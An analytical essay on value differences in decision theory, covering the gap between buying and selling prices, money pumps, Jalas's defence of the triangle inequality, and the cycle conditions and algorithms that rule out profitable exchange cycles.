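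Charles-Cadogan (2026) points out in *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* that a fixed weight on losses also gives no reason for the gap to shrink in larger trades. Suppose gaining an amount x adds √x in value and losing it subtracts λ√x. A buyer will pay at most p for m units, where λ√p = √m, so p = m/λ². A seller will accept no less than r for them, where √r = λ√m, so r = λ²m. If λ = 2, the selling price is sixteen times the buying price, whether the trade involves one unit or a hundred.

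Charles-Cadogan therefore lets the weight depend on how much the agent stands to gain and lose. In one example, with a different function for losses, a weight of 1.6 gives a buying price of 0.555 and a selling price of 2.56 for one unit. In another, the weight falls from 1.05 for one unit to 1.00002 for a hundred, and the gap nearly disappears. Symmetry would be a good approximation for large trades if real gaps behaved this way, but Charles-Cadogan chose these numbers for illustration, and the proof that the gap vanishes assumes that the weight approaches 1.

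If loss aversion causes the gap, people who are more averse to losses in gambles should have larger gaps. Chapman and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper with three measures of loss aversion and found little sign of such a link. They used lottery tickets partly so that both the gap and loss aversion would concern money. Some other studies did find a link, including one with students and one in Germany that used a physical object. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, that around half of US adults will accept gambles that lose money on average. Loss aversion may explain the gap for some people, but it is probably not the general cause.

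Another possible explanation is that people are reluctant to accept a bad deal. A buyer may like a mug and still refuse to pay more than a bargain price, while an owner who knows what mugs cost may refuse to sell for much less than that. Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, gave some participants a university water bottle that sold for £6.99 and asked others what they would pay for one. The median seller wanted £4 and the median buyer offered £1. Everyone then estimated the prices of water bottles at nine points in the market, from cheap to expensive, with prizes for accuracy. Owners and non-owners gave similar estimates. In a second experiment, sellers asked for roughly what they thought an item of that quality should cost, but buyers offered much less.

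Achtypi and colleagues also report an earlier study in which the price tag on some candy was either $1.49 or $4.00. The higher tag raised the average selling price from $1.58 to $2.88, but the average buying price only from $1.20 to $1.54. The higher tag seems unlikely to make losing the candy so much more painful, so this result fits the market explanation better than loss aversion.

A third explanation is caution. In a theory called Cautious Utility, which Chapman and colleagues consider one of the two best fits to their data, an agent who is unsure what a good is worth will sell only at the top of the plausible range and buy only at the bottom. This resembles an agent with a set of value functions. If one function values the mug at $3 and another at $7, a cautious agent pays at most $3 and accepts no less than $7. (The other theory, Salience Theory, attributes the gap to people giving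 too much weight to the good features of something they received for free.)

These explanations have different consequences for symmetry. If loss aversion is responsible, the agent evaluates the same change differently depending on its direction. If people are avoiding bad deals, the mug may be worth the same to them throughout, and their prices also reflect what they believe about shops. If they are being cautious, every candidate value function gives a symmetric difference, and only the choice of function depends on the direction of the trade. When buying and selling prices are unequal, neither price alone is a reliable measure of value differences, but the gap does not prove that those differences are asymmetric.

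### Why the direction of the gap matters

Suppose an agent would pay at most $3 for a mug and would not sell one for less than $7. A trader who sells this agent a mug and buys it back must charge $3 or less and then pay $7 or more, losing at least $4 each time. If the two prices were reversed, so that the agent would pay up to $7 and sell for as little as $3, the trader could sell the mug for $7, buy it back for $3 and keep $4. The agent would again have no mug, but $4 less. The trader could repeat this two-step money pump for as long as the agent's prices stayed the same.

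Both agents violate symmetry by $4, but only the second can lose money this way. An agent is safe from two-step pumps if its willingness to pay is no higher than its willingness to accept, or equivalently, if w(x→y) + w(y→x) ≤ 0. Symmetry is the special case in which the sum is exactly zero. An agent therefore doesn't need to close the usual gap to avoid being money-pumped. However, the gap does make the agent miss trades. At any price between $3 and $7 it neither buys nor sells, which is why so few mugs changed hands at Cornell.

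Many people have a gap opposite to the average. In surveys that Chapman and colleagues published in 2017, 24% to 32% of people would pay more for a ticket than they would accept for it. Some of these gaps may not be real, because the lists offered prices only at intervals, but a stricter count still leaves 15% to 22%. Someone with a reversed gap on one ticket had a 65% to 75% chance of having one on the other, so the reversals were not just carelessness. Chapman and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which 175 subjects priced two lotteries in six rounds of auctions, seeing the market price after each round. The share with reversed gaps was between 30% and 39% in every round and did not steadily fall. Nobody tried to run a money pump on these people, though, and they might have changed their prices after losing money once or twice.

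### Munro and Sugden's theory

A theory of choice can allow the usual gap between buying and selling prices and still exclude money pumps. Munro and Sugden (2001; journal version 2003) set out to build such a theory in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*. Their agent has a separate preference ranking for each reference point, which they mostly take to be the bundle of goods the agent currently holds. Each ranking is complete and transitive. But every trade moves the reference point and may change the ranking, so a series of trades could still go in a circle.

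Munro and Sugden use three bundles to show that an earlier theory by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman permits such circles. Bundle x has 1 unit of good A and 3 of good B, y has 2 of each, and z has 3 of A and 1 of B. In each swap, the agent adds up the values of its gains and losses. The first three rows below are their example, and the others follow from the same numbers.

| Swap | Good A | Good B | Total |
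|---|---|---|---|
| x to y | +12 | −10 | +2 |
| y to z | +12 | −10 | +2 |
| z to x | −14 | +17 | +3 |
| y to x | −13 | +9 | −4 |
| z to y | −13 | +9 | −4 |
| x to z | +13 | −18 | −5 |

The agent willingly swaps x for y, y for z and z for x, and would presumably pay a little each time. Yet it is reluctant to reverse any of these swaps, and the values of each swap and its reverse add up to −2. A trader could pump money from this agent with three bundles but not with two. The cycle is possible because each additional unit lost matters less. Losing two units of good A lowers value by 14, hardly more than the 13 for losing one, so the agent is willing to give up in one step what it gained in two.

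Munro and Sugden exclude such circles by adding a condition they call weak acyclicity. If an agent can get from x to y through a series of exchanges, each of which it is willing to make given what it holds at the time, then it must not strictly prefer x once it holds y. The usual gap satisfies this condition, but the reversed gap does not. An agent who has paid $7 for a mug and would now sell it for $3 would strictly prefer to have the $7 back.

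They defend the condition as an extension of an assumption in standard consumer theory, which already excludes cycles of choice. They also argue that people who trade in markets might learn to avoid preferences that others can exploit, and that reluctance to leave the status quo hinders every step of a cycle. They say they know of no evidence of cycles like the one in the table.

The argument from reluctance is weaker than it looks, since the agent in the table is reluctant over every pair of bundles and still trades in a circle. Later survey evidence on reversed gaps also suggests that many people violate the condition, at least for lottery tickets. Weak acyclicity therefore seems a better description of agents whom no one can pump than of people in general.

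Munro and Sugden also give a formula for preferences that satisfy the condition. In one version, an agent who holds a apples and p pears prefers bundles of x apples and y pears that make a^1.5/x + p^1.5/y smaller. Starting with four of each, this agent would give up at most 0.67 pears for a fifth apple. After that trade, it would want at least 1.47 pears to give the apple back. At these prices, both trades increase the function (½√x + ½√y)², first from 4 to 4.12 and then to 4.39. Every other exchange the agent would willingly make also increases it, so no series of these exchanges can return the agent to its starting bundle. The function gives the agent symmetric value differences, even though its buying and selling prices are far apart.

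### Writing circumstances into the good

Jalas accepts that the order in which an agent sees goods, or other circumstances, may affect how it values them, and proposes including those circumstances among the goods' properties. If ownership is a property, a mug the agent owns and a mug it doesn't own are different goods. The owned mug might be 7 away in value from having no mug, and the unowned mug 3 away. The selling price measures the first distance and the buying price the second. Each distance can be the same in both directions, so symmetry holds.

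But a purchase changes who owns the mug. After paying $3 for a shop's mug, the agent owns a mug that it values at $7. If it foresaw this, it would pay up to $7, and the gap would close. The remedy therefore works only for agents that fail to predict how much more they will value something once they own it. Munro and Sugden cite some evidence that people do fail to predict this.

The remedy also conflicts with Jalas's account of prices, in which the price is the value difference between owning a good and not owning it. Buying and selling then move the agent between the *same* two points in opposite directions, so unequal prices violate symmetry after all. To avoid this, the properties would also have to include whether the agent makes the comparison as an owner or a non-owner.

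Adding properties also affects what counts as completing an exchange cycle. An agent that buys a mug and then sells it has no mug, just as before. But if past events count as properties, "no mug, having owned one" differs from "no mug, never having owned one," so the agent has not returned to its starting point. The agent that buys at $7 and sells at $3 would then never complete a cycle, and so would not be in a money pump, although it would still lose $4 every time. Gustafsson's rule for when two outcomes count as the same would limit such redescription. Munro and Sugden avoid the problem by keeping the reference point separate from the bundle. Buying a mug changes how their agent ranks bundles but not what the bundles are, so it is always clear whether the agent has returned to its original bundle.

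Jalas's defense of the triangle inequality also relies on symmetry, to price the last exchange in a cycle, from y back to x. If symmetry holds only because owned and unowned goods are different points, the good the agent gets back may not be x.

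## Whether breaking the triangle inequality creates value from exchange

Suppose that value differences are symmetric and that an exchange cycle returns the same good the agent started with. Jalas defends the triangle inequality by considering what would happen if d(x,y) were greater than d(x,z) + d(z,y). The agent swaps x for z and then z for y, which Jalas takes to be better than swapping x for y directly. By symmetry, it can swap y back for x at the full d(x,y). It then has x plus a surplus M, which can be any positive amount smaller than d(x,y) − d(x,z) − d(z,y), and it can repeat the cycle as often as it likes. Jalas objects that such a model "incorporates a mechanism to create value from nothing," whereas real exchanges usually cost something and are free at best. A realistic model should therefore satisfy the triangle inequality.

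### What the argument leaves unstated

A distance has no sign, so we can't tell from it whether the agent pays or receives that amount. Jalas's argument requires the agent to pay on the way from x to y, since otherwise a shorter route would be no advantage, and to receive on the way back, since otherwise there would be no surplus.

This makes sense if the agent ranks the goods, pays d to move up the ranking and receives d to move down it. The agent must also be able to swap any two goods in either direction at exactly d. We call this arrangement two-way trading. Someone also has to take the other side, selling y to the agent cheaply by way of z and then buying it back at the higher direct price. Jalas mentions only that the return swap has the same value as the direct one.

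Given these premises, the argument works. Let x be the worst of the three goods and y the best, with d(x,z) = 3, d(z,y) = 4 and d(x,y) = 10, all in dollars. The agent pays $3 to swap x for z and $4 to swap z for y, then receives $10 for swapping y back for x. It ends up with x again and $3 more than it started with.

Whether the agent gains or loses depends on how it ranks the goods. If x were the best good and y the worst, the agent would receive $3 and $4 on the way to y and pay $10 to return, so it would lose $3 on the same cycle. Going through z is cheaper for an agent trading up, but an agent trading down would receive $7 instead of the $10 it could get by trading directly. The indirect route is therefore not "always preferable," contrary to Jalas's claim.

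The position of z matters less. If y is better than x and z is better than both, the agent pays $3 and receives $4 and $10, for a gain of $11. If z is worse than both, the gain is $9. Payments of $3 and $4 cannot cancel a payment of $10, whichever way they go. Jalas is therefore right that, under two-way trading, every violation of the triangle inequality leaves a cycle that is profitable in one direction.

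### A profitable cycle without a violation

The converse is false. If the ranking stays the same but d(x,z) = 6, d(z,y) = 7 and d(x,y) = 10, the triangle inequality holds, since 10 is less than 6 + 7 = 13 and the other two comparisons also hold. The table shows the agent's cash at each step of the cycle in both cases.

| Swap | Distances 3, 4 and 10 | Distances 6, 7 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x to z | −3 | −6 |
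| z to y | −4 | −7 |
| y to x | +10 | +10 |
| Total | +3 | −3 |
| Total if run backwards | −3 | +3 |

In the second case the agent loses $3 by following Jalas's route but can gain $3 by going the other way. It pays $10 to swap x for y, receives $7 for swapping y for z, and receives $6 for swapping z for x. This model satisfies every metric axiom, but if creating value from exchange makes a model unrealistic, it is as unrealistic as the first one.

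Some cycle is profitable however the agent ranks the goods, because no choice of plus and minus signs makes 6, 7 and 10 sum to zero.

The same is true of any three goods that are all at distance 1 from each other, because the three signed differences around the cycle sum to ±1 or ±3, never 0. Suppose the agent's preferences are transitive. It pays $2 to trade up from the worst good to the best in two steps, but receives only $1 for trading straight back. An agent with transitive preferences can therefore lose money on a cycle, because the sizes of its value differences are inconsistent with one another. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, use the size of this sum to detect circular preferences. When every comparison counts as 1, the sum has size 3 if the three preferences form a circle and size 1 if they don't.

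Jalas concludes that extra exchanges should either be negligible or "produce an increase in value compared to a direct exchange," which allows these cases. But if swapping through a third good produces more value than swapping directly, the agent can collect the larger amount in one direction and give back the smaller amount in the other, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

### Two-way trading puts all goods on a line

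If an agent's payments and receipts round a cycle sum to anything other than zero, the cycle is profitable in one direction or the other. Ruling out profit therefore requires a sum of exactly zero. For three goods ranked x, z, y from worst to best, this means

d(x,z) + d(z,y) = d(x,y).

The triangle inequality is weaker than this equation. It rules out a direct difference larger than the sum of the two intermediate differences, such as 10 against 3 + 4, but allows a smaller one, such as 10 against 6 + 7.

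Since value differences must add up exactly along the ranking, we can construct a value function from them. Let o be the worst good, set v(o) = 0, and let v(x) = d(o,x) for every other good x. If y is better than x, then o, x and y are in ascending order, so d(o,x) + d(x,y) = d(o,y). Rearranging gives d(x,y) = v(y) − v(x). If x is the better good, the two values change places. In either case

d(x,y) = |v(x) − v(y)|,

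so every good has a position on a single line, and the value difference between two goods is the distance between their positions. The bicycle, guitar and camera with differences of $40, $30 and $70 pass this test. The construction works for any number of goods as long as the agent can swap every pair, while markets with missing pairs or unequal terms need a more general condition.

A similar equation applies to currency trading. According to *Double Exponential Instability of Triangular Arbitrage Systems* (2012), Cournot pointed out in 1838 that three exchange rates round a cycle must multiply to 1 if a trader is to make no profit. Suppose one crown buys 2 florins and one florin buys 3 ducats. One ducat must then buy a sixth of a crown. If it bought a fifth, a trader could turn 1 crown into 6 ducats, then into 1.2 crowns. In the other direction, 1 crown would become 5 ducats, then 1⅔ florins,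 then about 0.83 crowns.

Logarithms turn Cournot's products into sums, which gives the same condition as before. Jiang and colleagues use this to show when goods have a "universal equivalent," a single set of prices that accounts for all the exchange rates between them. If every pair of goods is exchangeable, such prices exist exactly when exchanging through a third good yields the same amount as exchanging directly. This condition is also an equality, so it does not follow from the triangle inequality, which says only that the direct route is never longer than the detour.

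The construction depends on having one ranking for all the goods. Without it, checking goods three at a time can mislead. Consider a phone by itself, with a case, with a charger, and with both, and let the distance between two packages be the number of accessories by which they differ. Any three of the packages fit on a line. For example, the bare phone is 1 from the phone with a case, which is 1 from the phone with both, and the bare phone is 2 from the phone with both. But the four together don't fit on a line, because the two packages with one accessory would both have to be halfway between the bare phone and the full package. They would then be at distance 0 from each other, but they are 2 apart.

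If the agent ranks the case above the charger and will trade in either direction at prices equal to these distances, it can pay $1 to add the charger, pay $2 to exchange the charger for the case, and receive $1 for giving up the case. It loses $2 over the cycle, and would gain $2 by making the trades in reverse.

This is the only kind of exception. *On a weighted generalization of Kendall's tau distance* (2024) credits Menger with a proof that if every three points of a metric space fit on a line, then either the whole space does or it consists of four points arranged like the phones. An observer who doesn't know the ranking of five or more goods can therefore test whether they fit on a line by checking triples. Chvátal, de Rancourt and colleagues (2024), in *Metric Spaces in Which Many Triangles Are Degenerate*, proved that the observer can skip most of them. For a hundred goods, which form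 161,700 triples, the observer must check at least 4,950, and a well-chosen set of fewer than 11,667 is enough.

This is awkward for Jalas, who wants the category of metric spaces because it is general. Even ordinary geometry fails the test. Suppose an agent scores apartments on location and size, and measures the difference between two apartments as the straight-line distance between their scores. Apartment B scores 3 higher than A on location and the same on size. Apartment C scores the same as B on location and 4 higher on size. The three form a right triangle, so the distance is 3 from A to B, 4 from B to C, and 5 from A to C. If the agent prefers each apartment to the one before and values differences at $1 per unit of distance, it pays $7 to move from A to B to C and receives $5 for moving directly back to A.

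Goods may still have many dimensions, provided each agent reduces those dimensions to one when it trades. *Theory of pricing as relativistic kinematics* (2015) places goods in a space of several dimensions and has each consumer value them along a single line, whose direction can differ between consumers. Two consumers can therefore disagree about which of two goods is more valuable.

### The value difference as a fee

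Jalas's remark that exchange usually loses value suggests that d(x,y) could instead be a fee that the agent pays whenever it swaps x for y or y for x, regardless of which it prefers. The fee is never negative, so no cycle of swaps can make a profit, whatever the fees are.

With fees of 3, 4 and 10, Jalas's cycle costs $17, while going through z both ways would cost $14. The triangle inequality fails here, but this means only that the indirect route to y is $3 cheaper than the direct one. Jalas's surplus appears only if the agent pays to reach y and then *receives* the direct fee for coming back, but the agent has to pay fees in both directions.

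An agent that notices the cheaper route will never pay the direct fee, so its effective cost of getting from x to y is $7, the cost of the cheapest route. Cheapest-route costs always satisfy the triangle inequality, because a route from x to z followed by one from z to y is itself a route from x to y.

Schachermayer (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing under Proportional Transaction Costs*, uses this repair for currency markets. He assumes that a chain of exchanges, say from dollars to yen to euros, never gives a better rate than a direct exchange. He notes that this loses no generality if no closed chain makes a profit, since we can replace each direct rate with the rate of the best chain, assuming traders are smart enough to find it.

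Category theorists call a space with this kind of distance a Lawvere metric space. The distance from one point to another is the cost of getting there, which may differ from the cost of getting back. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) compares this to a city with one-way streets, and explains how to turn any network of costs into such a space. The fee reading therefore suits Jalas's mathematical setting well. But a fee measures how hard it is to exchange two goods, which may have little to do with how much more the agent values one of them. For example, two identical houses may be expensive to swap even though the agent values them equally.

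Large markets do have fees that violate the triangle inequality. Bordier, Frei and Stalder (2026), in *Dollar dominance*, report that 88% of foreign exchange transactions involve the US dollar, partly because traders exchanging two other currencies go through it. To identify such trades, they looked for pairs of dollar trades within a second of each other in which the dollars cancelled out. They also required that the route through the dollar be cheaper than the direct one at that moment, and that pure arbitrage, a sure profit from trading round a cycle, could not explain the trades. By this measure, about 90% of trading between the euro and the Australian dollar went through the US dollar in 2012, and more recently about 60%. For the euro against the yen, the pound or the Swiss franc, the share was about 10% to 30%. These traders saved money because the direct route cost more than the one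 through the dollar, but they did not create value from nothing.

The actual terms of a swap often combine a value difference with a fee. If the agent with differences of 3, 4 and 10 faces a fee of $1 on each swap, it pays $4 to get z and $5 to get y, and receives $9 for returning to x. The cycle earns nothing, and with any higher fee it would lose money. Reynolds, Soegner and Wagner (2020) apply the same idea to currencies, using the spread between dealers' buying and selling prices to estimate how far exchange rates can depart from Cournot's condition before a cycle becomes profitable.

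A form of the triangle inequality does rule out profitable cycles, but it applies to costs with a direction and a sign. It counts a receipt as a negative cost, and requires that keeping a good costs zero and that no chain of swaps costs less than the direct swap. A chain from x back to x then cannot cost less than zero, so it cannot make a profit. This is Schachermayer's condition, written with sums in place of products. The agent with differences of 6, 7 and 10 violates it, because swapping y for x costs −10 directly and −13 through z, although the absolute values, 10 and 13, satisfy the triangle inequality.

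### Who gains from the cycle

The agent with the odd valuations gets richer in Jalas's argument but poorer in money-pump arguments. The stamp collector, for example, paid 30 cents and ended up with the stamp she started with.

Under two-way trading, the profitable cycle and the money pump are the same cycle run in opposite directions. The agent with differences of 3, 4 and 10 gains $3 if it buys y through z and sells it back directly. If it buys y directly for $10 and sells it back through z for $4 and $3, it loses $3. It trades on its own terms at every step in both cases, so its valuations alone don't determine whether it profits. Jalas in effect lets the agent choose the order of the swaps, while in a money pump the trader chooses it.

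But the agent is more likely to find a willing partner for one direction than for the other. Suppose a trader has ordinary values of $0 for x, $4 for z and $9 for y. This trader would give the agent y for x and $10, then give z and $4 to get y back, and finally give x and $3 to get z back. The trader gains $1 on each swap, so the agent loses $3 in total. The trader would refuse to start Jalas's cycle, because it would have to give up z for x and only $3 when it values z at $4 more than x.

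No other set of values would change this. If a trader has a value function over its total holdings, including money, and accepts only swaps that leave it no worse off, it can't end a cycle with the same goods and less money, so the agent can never profit from it. To collect Jalas's surplus, the agent has to find someone whose terms are also inconsistent. If the agent's own valuations break the triangle inequality, it is exposed to a loss, but the violation alone gives it no way to gain.

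Philosophers have noticed a similar symmetry in betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair given a person's degrees of belief but together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone prices a $1 bet on the red horse at 30 cents, a $1 bet on the blue horse at 30 cents, and a $1 bet that one or the other will win at 50 cents. A bookmaker can sell them the two separate bets for 60 cents and buy the combined bet for 50, earning 10 cents whichever horse wins. If the bookmaker instead buys the separate bets and sells the combined one, the bettor is sure to earn 10 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports that Alan Hájek calls this reversed case a "Czech Book." Since the same prices could bring a sure gain, it is a further question whether being open to a sure loss is irrational.

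### Whether a realistic model can create value from nothing

In the model economy of *Thermal Macroeconomics* (2024), exchange moves money and goods between participants but never changes the total amount of either. If Jalas's agent lives in such an economy, its $3 surplus comes from whoever took the other side of the swaps rather than from nothing. That person loses $3 each time the agent gains $3, which is strange but consistent with the totals staying fixed.

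Exchange does regularly create value in the sense of what people care about. If you prefer someone's guitar to your camera and they prefer your camera to their guitar, a swap makes both of you better off without producing any new goods. Jalas's framework includes such gains. In one version of its account of sales, a transaction can take place whenever the buyer values the change of ownership at least as much as the seller does. If the seller values the change at $40 and the buyer values it at $60, a price of $50 leaves each of them $10 better off.

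Gains like these run out because once you have the guitar, neither of you wants to swap back. The problem with Jalas's cycle seems to be that the agent returns to where it started with extra money and can do it again. The premise would be more plausible if it said only that a realistic model should not let anyone do this indefinitely. Finance has a stricter condition, no arbitrage, which Schachermayer explains as the impossibility of making "something out of nothing." Even this is an idealization, since studies that Reynolds and colleagues cite have found departures from Cournot's condition in real currency markets.

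The no-arbitrage condition also concerns the terms on which people can trade, whereas Jalas's d describes what an agent thinks goods are worth. A shopper may have value differences of 3, 4 and 10 and never find a shop that would buy y back for $10 more than x. A model could describe these inconsistent valuations correctly and still contain no way to profit from exchange, because the shops set the prices. To derive the triangle inequality from the premise, Jalas would have to assume that agents can always trade at their own valuations. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the remark that real exchanges usually cost something, and if it were true, it would require much more than the triangle inequality.

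Requiring consistent valuations may even be unrealistic. Jiang and colleagues argue that circular inconsistencies in ranking data are not always errors and may be a real feature of the preferences, even when one person judges by several criteria. They propose measuring these inconsistencies by how far the observed differences are from the closest consistent set. For three goods, finding that set spreads the error equally over the three comparisons. Differences of 3, 4 and 10 become 4, 5 and 9, and differences of 6, 7 and 10 become 5, 6 and 11. Every number moves by 1 in both cases, so the two agents are equally inconsistent by this measure, although only the first violates the triangle inequality.

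Jalas proposes applying the condition to algorithms that learn how consumers value products. An algorithm that checked only the triangle inequality would reject the first consumer and accept the second, even though a trader could take $3 from either on every cycle.

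## The general condition for ruling out profitable exchange cycles

The exchange term w(x→y), the most an agent would pay to swap x for y, shows who pays and, together with w(y→x), whether the agent would reverse the swap on the same terms. Take the agent who values a camera at $130, a guitar at $160 and a bicycle at $200 but is somewhat reluctant to trade, and suppose its terms in dollars are these:

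| Gives up | Gets camera | Gets guitar | Gets bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0 | +25 | +60 |
| Guitar | −35 | 0 | +30 |
| Bicycle | −85 | −50 | 0 |

A trader can charge this agent $25 to swap the camera for the guitar and $30 to swap the guitar for the bicycle, but must then pay the agent $85 to swap the bicycle back for the camera, losing $30 overall. In the other direction, the trader collects $60 and pays out $50 and $35, losing $25.

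A trader who leads an agent round an exchange cycle can collect at most the sum of the exchange terms along it. The agent can therefore be money-pumped if and only if some cycle has a positive sum. On such a cycle, the trader can lower each price slightly, so that the agent is glad to accept, and still profit. This assumes that there are finitely many goods and that each term depends only on the two goods in the swap, so the agent doesn't revise its terms as it loses money.

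### A value function that every swap respects

No cycle has a positive sum if and only if there is a value function v such that, for every pair of goods,

v(y) − v(x) ≥ w(x→y).

This means the agent never pays more for a swap than the value it gains, and never accepts less than the value it gives up. *Weighted digraphs and tropical cones* (Joswig and Loho, 2015) and *Fair Integral Network Flows* (2019) both credit the result to the mathematician Tibor Gallai. *Interval Orders with Two Interval Lengths* (Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk, 2017) gives a short proof for costs, and reversing the signs turns it into a proof for exchange terms.

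One direction follows from assuming such a v exists and adding up the inequalities for the swaps in a cycle. Each good's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side sums to zero. The sum of the exchange terms is therefore zero or less.

For the other direction, suppose that no cycle has a positive sum, and pick any good o as a starting point. Let v(y) be the largest total of exchange terms along any path of swaps from o to y. A largest total exists because a path that visits some good twice contains a cycle, and cutting the cycle out never lowers the total. We therefore only have to compare paths without repeats, and there are finitely many of those. Now take the best path to x and add the swap from x to y. This is one way of reaching y, and its total is v(x) + w(x→y). Since v(y) is at least as large as the total of any path to y,

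v(y) ≥ v(x) + w(x→y),

which is the required inequality.

Starting from the camera in the example, the best path to the guitar is the direct swap, worth 25, because going through the bicycle gives only 60 − 50 = 10. The best path to the bicycle is also direct, worth 60, because going through the guitar gives 25 + 30 = 55. So v is 0 for the camera, 25 for the guitar and 60 for the bicycle. The agent's original values, which put the guitar 30 and the bicycle 70 above the camera, also satisfy the inequality. The terms allow any difference from $60 to $85 between the camera and the bicycle. Joswig and Loho prove that the terms determine the exact difference in value between two goods only if both goods lie on a cycle whose sum is zero.

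The result also covers markets where some swaps are unavailable. Boyadzhiyska and colleagues let the path to y begin at any good, including y itself, so every good has a value even if no path leads to it from o.

### The triangle inequality with a direction

In exchange terms, the triangle inequality for signed costs requires w(x→x) = 0 and, for all x, y and z,

w(x→z) ≥ w(x→y) + w(y→z).

The cost of a swap here is −w, so the agent must be willing to pay at least as much for a direct swap as it would pay in total for the same change in two steps.

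This condition is enough to keep the agent safe, since any chain of swaps from x back to x adds up to at most w(x→x) = 0, but it isn't necessary. Suppose the agent in the example would pay only $50 to swap the camera directly for the bicycle, but would still pay $25 to swap the camera for the guitar and then $30 to swap the guitar for the bicycle. This breaks the inequality, since 50 is less than 55. But lowering a term never raises the sum of any cycle, so the agent's terms are incoherent but still can't be exploited. Replacing each term with the highest total along any path between the same two items restores the inequality, here by raising the 50 to 55. This works exactly when no cycle has a positive sum, because otherwise repeating the cycle would raise the total without limit.

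Now suppose there is no gap, so that w(y→x) = −w(x→y) for every pair. Applying the inequality to the reverse journey gives

w(z→x) ≥ w(z→y) + w(y→x),

and changing all the signs turns this into w(x→z) ≤ w(x→y) + w(y→z). The two inequalities together force w(x→z) = w(x→y) + w(y→z). Without a gap, the directed inequality is therefore the exact additivity that puts all goods on a line.

With a gap, it describes the cautious agent, who has several candidate value functions and trades only on the least favorable one. For such an agent, w(x→y) is the smallest signed difference from x to y that any of its functions gives. These terms always satisfy the inequality, because the smallest difference over a whole journey can't be less than the smallest differences over its two parts added together. Conversely, any terms that satisfy the inequality could belong to a cautious agent. For each good o, define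 a value function by v_o(y) = w(o→y). The inequality gives

v_o(y) − v_o(x) = w(o→y) − w(o→x) ≥ w(x→y),

and the two sides are equal when o is x. The smallest difference that these functions give from x to y is therefore exactly w(x→y). An observer who saw only the agent's terms could not tell whether it was cautious about its values or had a single value function and disliked trading.

### A money pump that needs four goods

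If there is no gap, an observer can rule out profitable cycles by checking every set of three goods, provided that the agent will swap every pair. A gap can make this test miss a profitable cycle. This would happen, for example, if an agent would pay $1 for each of the swaps a→b, b→c, c→d and d→a, but demanded $10 for any other swap.

The cycle a→b→c→d→a gives the trader $4, but no shorter cycle makes a profit. Swapping a for b and back gives 1 − 10 = −9, and swapping a for c and back gives −20. A cycle of three swaps can include at most two of the $1 swaps, because three of them in a row pass through all four goods without returning to the first. Its sum is therefore at most 1 + 1 − 10 = −8.

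This agent has the usual gap between buying and selling terms on every pair, and it would pass any test of three goods at a time. It breaks the directed triangle inequality because w(a→c) = −10 is less than w(a→b) + w(b→c) = 2. As the $50 camera swap showed, that violation alone doesn't prove anyone can exploit the agent.

Checking only cycles of up to some fixed number of goods cannot rule out every profitable cycle, however large that number is. Suppose n goods are arranged in a ring, and the agent will pay $1 for each step round the ring in one direction but demands $n for any other swap. The trader makes $n by taking the agent round the full ring. Every other cycle includes at least one of the $n swaps and at most n − 1 of the $1 swaps, so the trader loses at least $1.

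### Searching for profitable cycles

Checking cycles one by one quickly becomes impractical. Four goods have 20 possible cycles, and ten goods have 1,112,073. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a shortest-path method, avoids listing them by building up the path totals used in the proof.

The algorithm records the best total found so far for each good. In each pass it checks every swap x→y. If the total for x plus w(x→y) exceeds the total for y, it raises y's total to that sum and records x as the source of the improvement. A path without repeats among n goods has at most n − 1 swaps, so if no cycle has a positive sum, the totals stop changing after n − 1 passes. An improvement in one extra pass means that some cycle is profitable. *Introduction to graph theory and basic algorithms* (2023) explains how to recover the cycle by following the recorded sources backwards.

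Here are the records for the four-good agent, starting from a and using the previous pass's records throughout:

| Pass | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The fourth pass raises the record for a from 0 to 4. This improvement traces back through d, c and b to a, so the profitable cycle is a → b → c → d → a. For ten goods, the algorithm makes ten passes over 90 swaps, or 900 comparisons instead of more than a million sums.

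### The round-trip loss as a distance

If an agent swaps x for y and back again at its own limits, a counterparty loses

ℓ(x,y) = −[w(x→y) + w(y→x)].

This is the round-trip loss. For the mug owner who buys at $3 and sells at $7, it is $4. In the opening table it is $10 between the camera and the guitar, $20 between the guitar and the bicycle, and $25 between the camera and the bicycle.

When the terms satisfy the directed triangle inequality, the round-trip loss is a pseudometric:

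- Identity holds because w(x→x) = 0.
- Symmetry holds because the formula adds the same two terms in either order.
- The loss is never negative, because 0 = w(x→x) ≥ w(x→y) + w(y→x).
- For the triangle inequality, add w(x→z) ≥ w(x→y) + w(y→z) to w(z→x) ≥ w(z→y) + w(y→x) and change the signs. The result is ℓ(x,z) ≤ ℓ(x,y) + ℓ(y,z).

The agent's exchange terms therefore do contain a distance, the round-trip loss, but it doesn't measure the difference in value. Under the agent's original values, the pairwise differences between the camera, guitar and bicycle are 30, 40 and 70, whereas the round-trip losses are 10, 20 and 25. If the agent kept the same values but stopped being reluctant to trade, all the losses would be zero.

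What the distance measures is friction. For any value function v that satisfies the theorem, we can write

w(x→y) = [v(y) − v(x)] − f(x→y),

where f(x→y) is zero or more. A safe agent therefore trades like one that has consistent values and charges itself a fee for every swap. The terms don't show how much of the gap belongs to each fee. With the original values, the fee is $10 for swapping the camera for the bicycle and $15 for swapping back. With the values 0, 25 and 60 from the proof, the fees are $0 and $25. The total is $25 in both cases, and it is always the round-trip loss. Unlike the value difference, then, the friction between two goods doesn't depend on which value function an observer picks.

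The round-trip loss also measures how much a cautious agent's candidate value functions disagree. In the example of the lawyer and the musician, one function puts the musical career 2 below the legal one and the other puts it 4 above, so the round-trip loss is 6. Both functions put the improved legal career 1 above the original, so the round-trip loss between those two is zero. The agent would swap one for the other and back without asking for anything extra, even though they differ in value.

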